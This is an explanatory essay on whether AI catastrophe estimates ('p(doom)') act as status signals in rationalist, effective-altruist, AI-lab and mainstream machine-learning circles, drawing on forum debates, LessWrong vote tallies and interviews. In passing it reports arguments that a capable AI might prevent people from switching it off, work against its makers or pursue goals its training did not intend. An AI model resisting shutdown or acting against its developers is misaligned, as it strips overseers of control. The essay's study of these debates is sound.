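# Pessimism and Optimism as Status Signals in AI Safety Communities

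## What would it mean for a doom estimate to be a status signal?

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that AI will end in catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Suppose a researcher's estimate is 30%. To people who expect human extinction unless governments stop the development of more powerful systems, 30% sounds complacent, and they may doubt that she understands the problem. At a machine learning conference, the same figure sounds alarmist, and listeners may question her sources. Her view is the same in both places, but the two groups draw different conclusions about her.

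In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But almost nobody would board a plane or take a drug that had a 10% chance of killing them, and many people thought Hubinger's post was a blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

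Some people who follow these debates suspect that reactions to a doom estimate influence the person giving it, so that people drift towards whatever number their own circle respects, high on some forums and low in some companies. This suspicion combines several claims, but the estimate itself is ambiguous enough to need clarifying first.

### What the number refers to

Broadly, p(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of its future for good. In practice, people define it more narrowly, in different ways. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) take individual estimates to refer typically to human extinction within the 21st century. They write p(doom|TAI) for the probability of extinction given that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically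 valuable task better than people. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists other readings, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after someone builds a superintelligence.

The researcher could honestly give four different answers from the same beliefs, depending on what she is asked, as some invented figures show. If she thinks transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50% chance of causing extinction by then if it does arrive, her p(doom) for the century is 0.6 × 0.5, leaving aside other causes of catastrophe. This is the 30% she gave at both tables. If a colleague wants the probability conditional on transformative AI arriving, her answer is 50%. If the colleague asks only about the next ten years, and she thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in that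 period and a 50% chance of causing extinction within it if it does, her answer is 10%. If "doom" also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control, and she gives those a further 20% chance if transformative AI arrives, her figure for the century rises to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

Real estimates vary in the same way. In a 2023 podcast interview, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a rough figure of 50% for doom shortly after AI systems reach human level, and 10–20% for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* headlined the interview as a 50% chance of doom. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* replies to a book that treats extinction as nearly guaranteed if anyone builds superintelligence. It gives 2.6% for misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) killing or disempowering everyone,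 and perhaps another 8% for people using AI to bring about the same result in other ways, so its p(doom) is about four times as high if misuse counts as doom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Because "badly" covers more than extinction and his figure has no ten-year limit, it doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger.

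The confusion can make people who agree appear to disagree, as well as the reverse. A commenter under King's essay imagines Alice, who says 90%, and Bob, who says 5%. Both think AI will very likely take power away from humanity, and neither is especially concerned that it will kill everyone, but only Alice counts the loss of power as doom. People also differ over whether to report an independent impression, based only on their own assessment of the arguments, or a figure that also gives weight to what others believe. Two different estimates, whether from two people or from one person on two occasions, are therefore not evidence of social pressure unless it is clear that they measure the same thing. King and others go further and think the term does so much harm that people should drop it.

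### Four overlapping groups

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an online forum for improving human reasoning and decision-making, and many of its members and institutions are in Berkeley, California. Its most influential writer on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued in print since at least 2008 that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. It is normal in the community to attach explicit probabilities to uncertain events.

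Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to see AI catastrophe as one of the most pressing problems. They talk on the EA Forum, which opened in 2014 with posts from an earlier group blog and has the support of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Safety teams in AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind study and try to control the systems that their employers build and sell. Team members care what their colleagues think, like anyone else, but they also have managers who decide their pay and promotion.

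The mainstream machine learning community is far larger than the other three. Its members are university and industry researchers who publish at the big technical conferences, mostly on how to make models more capable, more efficient or easier to understand, and few of them work on extinction risk.

One person may belong to several of these groups. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, is well known on LessWrong, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. The groups still have to be kept separate here, because the suspicion is that the same estimate raises a person's standing in one group and lowers it in another. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (2026), openly merges them, using "AI researcher", "AI safetyist" and "rationalist" as near-synonyms for someone who thinks AI might kill everyone. That shortcut is harmless for his purpose,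 which is to persuade outsiders that the fear is sincere. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, uses the term "reference network" for the people who matter to someone's social and professional success. To know which way a researcher might feel pushed, one has to know who is in her reference network, which her job title may not reveal.

### Status, signals and gradients

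Status is the respect and influence a person has within a particular group. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), a review of the empirical literature, similarly defines it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, and distinguishes it from power, money and belonging. Status and belonging are easy to confuse. *Desperately Seeking Status*, a study of narcissism, illustrates the difference with *The Simpsons*, in which Mr Burns has high status but nobody likes him, while people like Homer Simpson but do not look up to him. A researcher who keeps a p(doom) of 3% to herself so that dinner with her friends stays pleasant is protecting her place among them. If she keeps quiet because she expects colleagues to stop taking her papers seriously, she is protecting her status. Either motive could distort the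 estimates people report, and accounts of "social pressure" often don't specify which was involved.

Groups tend to give status to people who seem competent at the group's central tasks and willing to help others, according to *Be careful what you wish for* (2024). Members can't observe these qualities directly, so they rely on signals. A status signal is a statement or act from which a group infers qualities it respects, such as seriousness, competence or loyalty, whether or not the speaker intends it. The essay *In partial defence of p(doom)* is unusually frank about making this inference. If someone who works on making AI more capable at a leading company has a p(doom) below 1%, the writer concludes that this person is probably unfamiliar with the arguments or "maybe dumb in some ways". If the estimate is 80%, the writer assumes they agree on the big picture and moves on to what people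 in such a job should do. The writer is using the number as a quick test of competence, which may be reasonable for a listener who is sure of the arguments. A machine learning professor could apply the same test but favor low estimates over high ones.

A doom estimate could also signal loyalty to a group. In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, the philosopher Daniel Williams develops the hypothesis that groups embrace beliefs outsiders find absurd because holding them shows commitment. The anthropologist John Tooby, whom Joshi quotes, argues that a plain practical truth doesn't show membership because any honest person might say it. On this account, a very high or very low p(doom) would signal loyalty better than a moderate one. But someone simply persuaded by the arguments would give the same extreme number as someone showing loyalty, so we can't tell the two apart from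 the number alone.

King writes that the expression "p(doom)" has become a shibboleth, a word that identifies its user as a member, and that many people have also started to use a *high* p(doom) as an ingroup signal. These are separate claims, since a person can use the word and give a low figure. King calls his essay "complete speculation", informed by a great deal of arguing on Twitter, so it offers little more than a hypothesis to test.

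The status gradient is the direction in which changing a stated view would raise someone's standing. For the researcher with her 30%, that means a higher estimate at the first table and a lower one at the second. The direction can also change along the scale. Moving from 30% to 60% might win her respect in a group where moving on to 99.9% would make her look like a crank. *Be careful what you wish for* reports that people also lose standing when others see them wanting it, so anyone who picked a number to impress has a reason to hide it.

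### Belief and temperament

"Optimist" and "pessimist" are awkward words for this subject because they usually describe character. As labels for beliefs, they mean someone whose p(doom) is low or high relative to the group under discussion. The same researcher can therefore be an optimist in one group and a pessimist in another, whatever her mood. A cheerful person may put the chance of catastrophe at 80%, and a gloomy one may put it at 1%. The labels also don't describe how hard someone works towards a good outcome, which people with any estimate can do.

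When people confuse the meanings, they start to see an estimate as a virtue or a failing. They take a low number for wishful thinking or healthy confidence, and a high number for morbidity or courage. It also becomes hard to tell what a group is rewarding. A company that promotes calm, constructive people may be rewarding how its staff talk about risk, regardless of the probability they assign to it.

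A sceptic thinks the case for AI catastrophe is weak, whereas an optimist may find the case serious but expect people to solve the problem in time. "Doomer" is an often pejorative label for someone with a high p(doom), but someone with a p(doom) of 5% who favours regulation can easily be called one too. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), described how people who want faster AI development have made the word almost a slur against those who would slow or regulate the technology. *Some reasons to not say doomer* suggests "AI pessimist" for people who think a bad outcome is quite likely, and "AI concerned" for those who only think the danger is worth worrying about.

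### Four claims in one

The statement that doom estimates are status signals can mean any of the following:

1. A group gives more respect to people who hold a certain view.
2. Members of the group notice this.
3. Members change what they say because of it.
4. Members change what they believe because of it.

People often argue for one of these and conclude another. Each needs its own evidence.

Ideally, an experiment would test whether a group respects a view. Two sets of readers would rate the writer's judgement after reading the same essay, which would end with a doom estimate of 5% for one set and 60% for the other. Forum votes, invitations and job offers are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because the post with the more popular estimate may also be the better post.

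To find out whether members notice that an estimate affects a person's status, one could ask them how colleagues would treat someone who announced a given figure, then compare their answers with how colleagues do treat such a person. The answers may be wrong. Many people on a forum might keep quiet for fear of contempt that hardly any reader feels, or they might be unaware of a real penalty because nobody has yet announced a figure that would incur it.

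A change in what people say is a gap between a person's stated estimate, the number she gives to an audience, and her private estimate, the number she believes. Stating a view other than one's own because of social pressure is called preference falsification. The best evidence would be the same person answering the same question twice, once under her own name and once in a way nobody could trace to her. A difference between two groups' averages would not establish such a gap, because people with high estimates may be more likely to join one of the groups. People can also adjust their answers to suit an audience without lying. The researcher with the invented figures could truthfully please both tables by telling the first 50%, meaning her conditional estimate, and the second 10%, meaning her estimate for the coming decade.

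Changes in belief are the hardest to establish. Joshi argues that social rewards can change what people believe as well as what they say, because people are fairly good at detecting insincerity, saying one thing while thinking another is uncomfortable, and keeping track of who is in the room is tiring. Believing what one's community values avoids all three problems. People need not notice the reward. Social incentives affect which evidence a person looks for and how she weighs it, but when she examines her own thinking she finds only her reasons, so asking people whether their group has influenced them settles little. In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams defends the general hypothesis that human belief formation responds to social rewards and punishments. This makes such an effect on p(doom) plausible but doesn't show that it occurs. Showing it would require private estimates that move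 when people change groups without meeting new arguments, which is hard to find because groups nearly always supply arguments along with approval.

Joshi expects the effect when being wrong has almost no consequences for the individual, other people scrutinise the belief, and the evidence is too complex to check easily. Estimates of p(doom) clearly meet the third condition, and in some circles they meet the second. The first fits less well. One person's estimate will rarely change whether AI causes a catastrophe, and this is the kind of consequence Joshi has in mind for voters. But safety researchers choose careers and sometimes leave jobs based on their estimates, and a few help decide which systems to build, so they have more reason than voters to get the answer right.

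Even solid evidence for all four claims would not establish the true risk. Medical schools respect students who believe that germs cause disease, and the students know it, but the belief is still correct. Joshi concludes that a belief formed for its social rewards lacks justification, so its holder should become less confident. He does not recommend adopting the opposite belief. Applied to p(doom), this gives a person at 95% whose friends all admire high numbers a reason to lower their estimate somewhat, and a person at 1% whose colleagues all admire low numbers a reason to raise theirs.

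Goedecke objects to outsiders who explain warnings of AI doom as public relations or a way to lift share prices. He points out that people who hold these views have been spelling them out for over two decades, starting when the subject was still science fiction. That record is good evidence that many of them mean what they say, but much weaker evidence about how they came to believe it, because on Joshi's account a belief that began as a bid for approval would by now feel entirely sincere.

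## Does a high doom estimate raise a person's standing on rationalist and effective-altruist forums?

In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere posted an essay on the EA Forum about why very high doom estimates made him uneasy. He took the risk seriously, putting the chance of doom at around 10% and the chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would be feasible and affordable by 2070 at around 40%. But it bothered him to meet people who were close to certain. One of them, at an EA social event, gave a 96% chance of doom by 2070, and this person's answers on a standard calibration exercise showed that they judged their own uncertainty poorly.

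Sempere had noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think AI is more dangerous, and he suspected a social cause. He wrote that it "might be the case" that the movement's leaders there identify arguments for high risk and short timelines (the expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon) with "the rational". Newcomers would then have a strong incentive to be persuaded and to come up with more arguments on the same side. If he is right, a low estimate does unusual harm to a person's standing, because rationalists value good reasoning above almost anything else and would take the low estimate as a sign of reasoning badly.

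### What Sempere saw

Sempere's most specific example concerns the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's method of estimating the risk, which was to split it into a chain of steps that must all happen and multiply their probabilities. This method tends to give low answers even when every step is likely. For example, six steps at a hypothetical 70% each give about 12%. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued that the method is biased towards low numbers. Sempere thought Soares might be right and wanted to give some weight to each possibility, but he felt that his social circle expected him to treat the question as closed.

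Going along with friends on how to estimate p(doom) can change the final number a lot. Suppose someone would say 80% if she ignored the chain and 12% if she trusted it. If she thinks Soares has an even chance of being right, she says 46%. If she accepts that he has settled the matter, she says 80%. She reaches the higher number just by agreeing with her friends on a technical point, without anyone telling her what her p(doom) should be.

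Sempere also drew on his time at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019. He thought that taking people out of their normal lives for long stretches made them unreasonably receptive to strange ideas, true or false. He quoted a cofounder who had left CFAR and wrote that it "always fetishized the end of the world". The cofounder also wrote that its workshops had a mostly hidden aim of frightening people about AI in a particular way and perhaps recruiting them for projects like MIRI's. An ESPR instructor told Sempere that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to correct these problems.

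Sempere said he was reacting to a worldview he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held, and that he didn't necessarily expect his experience at the camp to generalise. This caution is appropriate because his main observation has several possible explanations. People who move to Berkeley hear the arguments in more detail, from the people who know them best. Some move because they are already becoming more worried, and would have raised their estimates anyway. Others may want to impress their new friends. Sempere didn't count how many people changed their minds or ask what they believed in private, so we can't tell from his essay how much each explanation contributes. He is surely right that isolation makes people easier to persuade of false things as well as true ones. That makes their new estimates poor evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that the estimates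 are too high.

When Sempere posted the essay on the Motte, a separate discussion forum, an anonymous reader agreed with him and added that being all in on AI risk "has social cachet". The reader argued that climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons already attract plenty of qualified and powerful people, including Bill Gates, so someone who wants status from important work may look for a less crowded problem. That could explain why a person takes up AI safety, but not why they would then give an estimate of 80% rather than 10%, since either number is high enough to justify the career.

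### Pressure from the wider culture

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, replied to Sempere at length and thanked him for writing the essay. He suspected that Sempere's friends were confusing modest claims about Carlsmith's method with extravagant ones. Bensinger thought it was fair to find Soares's argument compelling, or to doubt that multiplying probabilities across stages is reliable in general. But he rejected the claims that Soares had refuted the other side so completely that no reasonable person could disagree, and that one could assume without checking that AI risk doesn't depend on a chain of steps. If people around Sempere were promoting those claims, Bensinger wrote, Sempere deserved credit for resisting them.

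Bensinger also granted that there was some social and psychological distortion in the Bay Area, but he thought there was more in the opposite direction in the much larger culture outside rationalism and effective altruism. The idea that AI might rise up and kill everyone sounded very weird to him, like science fiction, and he found it hard to take seriously on an emotional level. Having time to think it through and friends to discuss it with had helped him weigh the arguments on both sides. On this view, a newcomer's estimate rises in Berkeley because the outside pressure to dismiss the idea has lifted. He added that if Sempere had found the idea easy to entertain before he joined, and now felt pushed to accept it, Sempere was probably right about his own case.

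The two accounts are compatible, because the pressures could act on different parts of the scale. Fear of ridicule makes it hard to go from dismissing the danger to giving it 10%. Someone already at 10%, whose friends all take AI risk seriously, might feel pressure to move towards 80%. The wider culture's contempt may be stronger overall but matter little to someone who seldom meets it. *The Seeker's Game* (2023), a collection of anonymous portraits from Berkeley, describes a person in this position. "Fang" has most of his friends and colleagues in effective altruism, and fears that they would stay only superficially involved with him if he decided that his calling was elsewhere. He finds it difficult to take a fresh look at AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend), because he learned about it from writings that have partly become orthodoxy. However, his fear is about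 leaving the movement, and he doesn't report that anyone would think less of him for a low p(doom).

Another reply is that knowledge makes people pessimistic. One EA Forum commenter argued that people become more worried as they think more seriously about the question, and that their estimates level off at different points but almost always far above 10%. A related comment linked optimism to misunderstanding the state of the debate. If that were true, forum users who admired high estimates would be admiring people who had done the reading. But the people who study AI risk for years are mostly those who found it plausible to begin with. Sempere argues that this selection also affects which arguments get written. The commenter's rule also has exceptions, some of them well known on the forums.

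### Gloom in company

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has since left LessWrong, described a panel of senior researchers whose gloom he read as a performance for applause. Applause for despair is fairly direct evidence of what an audience likes, but weaker evidence about the panel's sincerity. A researcher who sincerely expects the worst, and uses some dark humour to hold the audience's attention, will get the same applause as one who is exaggerating. To tell them apart, Turner would have needed to know what the panellists said about their prospects in private.

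Kat Woods, who has spent years on effective-altruist projects, wrote on the EA Forum that there seemed to be two kinds of researcher at an AI safety retreat: those who thought most AI safety research was useless, and those who thought all of it was. She meant this as a dark joke about a real pattern. She explained the pattern by saying that people who work on a hard problem feel its difficulty every day, and that research at the edge of what anyone knows always involves confusion and failure. Others sometimes take it as evidence that gloom is fashionable. Woods compared AI safety with flight, which Wilbur Wright thought was fifty years away two years before he helped build an aeroplane that flew. In her view, somebody could solve alignment the following year even if researchers felt it was hopeless.

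Woods was not very optimistic herself. She thought a p(doom) of up to 95% was defensible if things continued as they were, and objected only to how confidently some people expected failure. Her anecdote isn't strictly about p(doom), since a person could think that current safety research is useless but the danger is small, or that the research is excellent but will come too late.

In the comments, Woods raised a possibility closer to Turner's. Another participant had said that promising new research directions were becoming rarer as the field grew, and that most people who had been around for a long time agreed. Woods suggested that the ideas might not have got worse, and that perhaps the people he talked to had become so pessimistic that any new idea looked bad to them, especially if he spent a lot of time with people from MIRI. This would matter for status, because in a circle where every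 proposal seems doomed, the person who explains why it will fail looks clever more often than the person who proposes it. Neither Woods nor the other participant offered a way to check whose impression was right.

*The Seeker's Game* gives a closer but narrow view. The interviewer visited Berkeley in February 2023, a month after Sempere's essay, formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with around thirty. Most were involved in alignment to some extent. It profiles about ten of them under invented names, some chosen because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising.

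One of them, "Romeo", had arrived for an AI safety programme and felt as if he had finally come home. He liked being among people who took the possibility of the world ending seriously. This supports a common reply to Turner and Sempere, that members of these communities share a concern rather than a mood. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% could give Romeo what he was looking for. "Ajax" fits that reply less well. He tries to feel what it would be like if everyone he loved were killed, because he wants to let go of "all delusional positivity" and keep his mind clear. For him, despair is mental discipline. If many people in a community think this way, a hopeful colleague will look undisciplined to them, whatever her arguments. A third, "Antony", keeps flinching away from scenarios with a very high p(doom) because he finds them oppressive, which would tend to lower his estimate.

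Other portraits in the collection show people who care a great deal about how others judge them. One young researcher came to Berkeley to find mentors, and he avoids asking questions that might sound stupid because he fears that potential mentors would dismiss him. Another worries that he is drifting towards prestige without meaning to, and that colleagues who cultivate it will leave him behind. The three portraits about doom, however, describe relief, dread and self-discipline, and none of the three people says he has adjusted an estimate to be admired.

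### The reception of "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He argued that humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He said people should therefore stop counting on success and try to raise the log odds of survival, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the probability of survival. On this scale, raising *p* from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds. Someone who expects to fail can still do a lot of good by this measure, and Yudkowsky called that good "dignity".

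The date left readers unsure how much was a joke. A colleague who had checked his answer with Yudkowsky and Soares explained that only the title and one reply near the end were jokes, and that the pessimism was sincere. He also denied that MIRI required its staff to be pessimistic. He had surveyed them a year earlier, and the five researchers who answered put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. All five estimates are high, but their spread suggests that MIRI's staff didn't all have to agree with its founder.

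Many readers disliked the post. One of the best-known replies opened with an obscenity and said that trying to "die with dignity" was tantamount to giving up. Another reader wrote that seeing the post so strongly upvoted "makes me feel like I'm going crazy", and asked the people who had upvoted it to explain themselves. Their answers are more useful than the vote total:

- Several wanted to reward candour. One of them thought humanity's chance of success was about 30%, disagreed with Yudkowsky, and upvoted him anyway because people should share their beliefs openly.
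- One wished they could give him a hug that would help, and the upvote button was the nearest thing.
- One had read a private draft of his arguments, thought it far better than the post, and upvoted the post as a substitute.
- One said that whatever Yudkowsky and MIRI considered the most likely scenario was what they considered most likely too, because the quality of MIRI's reasoning seemed so high.

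The last answer shows status affecting an estimate, but the status is Yudkowsky's. This reader respects him and takes their number from him, and doesn't seem to be giving a high number to gain respect. A forum could become very pessimistic this way without rewarding anyone for pessimism. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum contributor thought the habit common enough to warn people against it.

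Within days, Jeffrey Ladish posted a well-liked reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. Ladish found Yudkowsky's framing demotivating and depressing, but he assumed for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky was right about the odds. Yudkowsky's colleague read the angry reply as being about attitude too. So much of the opposition to the post didn't dispute its probability. Readers may have agreed with the probability, they may have found it easier to object to the tone, or the post may just have been about tone.

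### What the votes show

LessWrong shows a running total of readers' votes, called karma, beside each post. Long after the year is over, its users also vote on which posts have proved valuable, marking them as good, important or extremely important for 1, 4 or 9 points. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 168 of that year's 5,330 posts qualified for this second vote, and 161 of them finished with a positive score. These are some that bear on doom:

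| Post from 2022 | Position | Karma by 2025 | Place in the later vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (Yudkowsky) | Doom is close to certain | 929 | 1st |
| "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (Christiano) | The risk is serious, but Yudkowsky is overconfident | 898 | 3rd |
| "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments" | Mixed | 395 | 116th |
| "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (Katja Grace) | The usual case for doom has large gaps | 371 | 18th |
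| "Death with Dignity" (Yudkowsky) | Doom is very likely | 354 | 2nd |
| "Don't die with dignity" (Ladish) | Accepts the odds for argument's sake, rejects the attitude | 280 | Did not take part |

Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic well-known writer on the site, took the first two places in that year's vote. This is the best evidence in the voting record for the claim that pessimism earns respect. But Christiano's long list of disagreements with him came third, and had almost as much karma as the post it answered. Grace's list of weaknesses in the argument for doom had slightly more karma than "Death with Dignity". Ladish's post missed the second vote because nobody had written the required review of it, so its absence doesn't show that voters rejected it.

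Karma and the later review vote differ considerably. "Death with Dignity" ranked only about 25th among the year's posts by karma. Such differences are normal for the site: *2019 Review Voting Results* reported little correlation between karma and the later vote that year or the year before. Neither figure can therefore simply be treated as a measure of what LessWrong respects. A reader may also call a post extremely important because everyone argued about it for a year, without believing its claims.

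Votes don't show whether readers are responding to a post's doom estimate, its prose or its author's fame. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, would draw many readers there with almost anything he posted. Users who might have downvoted pessimistic posts could also have left.

### Respected people with lower estimates

Paul Christiano did well on the forums with a p(doom) much lower than Yudkowsky's, which suggests that standing doesn't rise steadily with p(doom). The higher of Christiano's rough figures from 2023 was 50%, while Yudkowsky was nearly certain of doom. Yudkowsky still gave him backhanded praise. In a discussion that MIRI released in November 2021, he said that Christiano's ideas were all wrong, but that he was "one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas at all", and that with ten more of him something might go right. Yudkowsky admired Christiano's ambition about the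 problem, which a person can have at any p(doom).

Rohin Shah is a clearer case because his estimate was lower. In an interview about reasons for optimism, he gave roughly a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention by people worried about the risk, mainly because developers would probably fix problems as they came up. His optimism did not make him an outsider. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticised Yudkowsky, the leading pessimist, and Shah was one of two commenters who persuaded its author that an example might be unfair to Yudkowsky. Nevertheless, one of Sempere's fellow forecasters noted that people placed Shah at the sceptical end of the debate even though he still thought AI was a very big deal. The forecaster thought this showed how far the whole discussion had moved from what educated people elsewhere believe.

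In March 2023 Quintin Pope went further than either of them, with a long rebuttal of a podcast on which Yudkowsky had called the end of humanity nearly certain. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope described himself as an "alignment insider" whose estimate of doom was around 5%, and went through the interview claim by claim. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution shaped people to want the foods that helped their ancestors reproduce, but they ended up loving ice cream, which didn't exist in the ancestral environment, and that an AI might similarly end up with goals its training was not meant to produce. Pope replied that people simply learn to seek out ice cream because eating it triggers reward circuits that evolution gave them. He concluded that AI developers should avoid rewarding a system for bad actions. He admitted that this wouldn't be easy, but he saw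 no need for a wholly new approach to AI.

EA Forum readers thanked Pope. One wrote "Please write more!" but wondered whether his arguments would hold if somebody deliberately rewarded an AI for doing harm. Another, who had no background in machine learning, said the post had helped them understand the other side. On LessWrong, the post did respectably in the later vote on that year's posts, ranking 86th in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. A post arguing that alignment is difficult ranked 80th. The organisers counted 6,264 posts written in 2023, of which 209 had at least one review and a positive total. They chose 50 for permanent display, and neither post was among them.

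These cases show that forum members don't simply give respect in proportion to p(doom), but a high estimate could still help newcomers. All three men knew the pessimists' arguments in detail. Pope said he wrote his post because optimists tended not to engage with those arguments. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop an internal language that outsiders rarely bother to learn, though Pope himself had learned this one. If readers take a low estimate as a sign that someone hasn't understood the debate, a 10,000-word technical rebuttal shows them otherwise. A newcomer who says "5%" over dinner hasn't shown that understanding, while one who says "80%" may not need to. A high estimate could therefore raise a newcomer's standing a lot but barely affect an established researcher's, and these counterexamples describe only established researchers.

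The examples also stop at about 5%. In the comments on Sempere's essay, one person described settling near that figure after partly deferring to more worried experts and then discounting their estimates. Another commenter asked why people said 1 in 20 and not 1 in 1,000. This person argued that the uncertainties were so large that honest estimates should span many orders of magnitude, yet hardly anyone gave 0.1% or 0.001%. The commenter suspected that people were using 5% to mean "can't rule it out". Perhaps 5% is about the lowest estimate a person can give and still be seen as taking the problem seriously. If so, Romeo's kind of community would put pressure on estimates after all, but only at the bottom of the scale, and a researcher would lose no standing by moving from 80% to 10%.

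### The mood since 2025

Most of this testimony comes from 2022 and 2023, and more recent evidence is thin. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on LessWrong in 2025, a contributor complained that the AI risk community around the site had been following basically the same strategy for a very long time, and discussed it under the heading "Scaring people". The contributor thought doom was plausible but probably "not as dire as it always seems", and suggested that if 2028 arrived with more signs of growing danger but no actual catastrophe, people should consider whether to attend to their own emotional state before their plans for AI. This member thought the gloom had lasted and felt able to say so on the forum.

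In a November essay that soon appeared on the EA Forum, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, for relying on parables and vague theory instead of evidence. The three writers, whose critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, said that the AI safety community has no single unifying argument but does have a central figure in Yudkowsky. If they are right, his estimate still has more influence than any other member's, more than three years after "Death with Dignity". But the community's typical p(doom) could rise or fall while he remains its central figure, and two essays by people with a complaint can't show which has happened.

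## What do optimists and sceptics report about being dismissed as naive?

In 2023 Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong writer, posted an argument that alignment might be relatively easy. He then commented that it was slightly stressful to have posted it, because he imagined that some users would consider the suggestion morally wrong or "an act of defection", as if he weren't taking the topic seriously enough. He didn't know how accurate this impression was.

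The people who answered him were friendlier than he had feared. One said his worry was exactly why it was "wonderful and important" that he had posted. Another thought he was on the right track "and also super wrong", congratulated him on being specific enough to be wrong, and told him not to let his vague mental image of Yudkowsky confuse his intuitions. A third tried to explain the worry by saying that many LessWrong users push back against suggestions that alignment might be easy because they believe that most people are far too optimistic and that AI companies acting on such optimism could cause a catastrophe. This commenter also wondered whether some people distort their estimates to offset other people's recklessness.

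Nobody who replied to Sotala accused him of defecting. His comment is good evidence that a respected member expected disapproval, but it does little to show that the forum would have disapproved. However, Sotala had a reputation to protect him. Someone with the same fear and no reputation might have kept quiet, leaving no record.

### Ideas that someone has already answered

One reader of Sotala's post had a more ordinary explanation for impatience with optimists. The reader wrote that every week somebody says they may be naive but asks why we can't just do X, when X is already well known and people don't think it is enough. Sotala's effort and reputation set his post apart, but people could easily mistake it for one of these suggestions.

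People who dismiss optimists have a serious defence. It takes one line to suggest switching off a dangerous AI, and several pages to explain why a capable AI might prevent us. A forum that answered every such suggestion in full would do little else. They also have reason to be demanding. If they are right that a superintelligent AI could work against its makers, a safety plan has to survive an intelligent opponent, and listing ways that things could turn out well isn't enough.

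An exchange from April 2022 fits this defence closely. Three weeks after "Death with Dignity", an optimistic LessWrong user wrote that the pessimists had argued with optimists for so long that they had convinced themselves every way out was hopeless. The user also thought that the community dismissed proposals more readily the less mathematical they were. One person replied that the pessimists had examined these proposals "hoping to find gold" and had been disappointed. Another said that people who favour such proposals usually don't know how much has already been written about them. After a further reply, the original poster agreed with "pretty much all" of it, said they now appreciated why the problem was so hard, and suggested a website where newcomers could pick a solution and read how far anyone had got with it. This optimist found the objections convincing, so the exchange can be explained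 without reference to status.

Even so, an old proposal can turn out better than its critics expected. The optimist's list of neglected approaches included regulation and pressure on companies. About three years later, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said that some of the most concrete progress on the worst risks included a draft European code of practice for AI, export controls on chips and companies' own safety policies. Someone replied that these efforts had probably done more harm than good, so whether they helped is still disputed.

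Habitually dismissing optimistic posts can be sensible, but it can also make a community slow to notice good news. Suppose people write 50 posts a year arguing that alignment is easier than most think, and 48 of them repeat old ideas. A reader who skips all 50 is right to do so 96% of the time, but she misses the two new arguments. If alignment is easier than she believes, she would have learned it from those two posts.

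### The "AI optimists"

Quintin Pope's long rebuttal of Yudkowsky had a respectful reception, but an essay he published later in 2023 with Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, had a cooler one. The essay argued that AI would be easy to control. Nate Soares posted some quick objections on LessWrong, ending with "Overall take: unimpressed." Pope replied that he was "more frustrated and annoyed than 'unimpressed'".

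They quarrelled partly over the claim that AI systems are "white boxes". Soares took this to mean that researchers can look inside a neural network and understand how it works, which they mostly can't. Pope said he and Belrose meant instead that developers train a network by adjusting its internal settings directly, which gives them much more control than if they could only try things and see what came out. He argued that this advantage holds even if nobody understands the finished system.

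They also disagreed about human values. Soares thought the essay confused knowing what people want with caring about it. He said nobody had ever disputed that an advanced AI would be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Pope answered that the essay had been about caring all along. He thought human values were easy for a network to learn and to use in its decisions, so developers would get an aligned AI before they got one capable of destroying civilisation.

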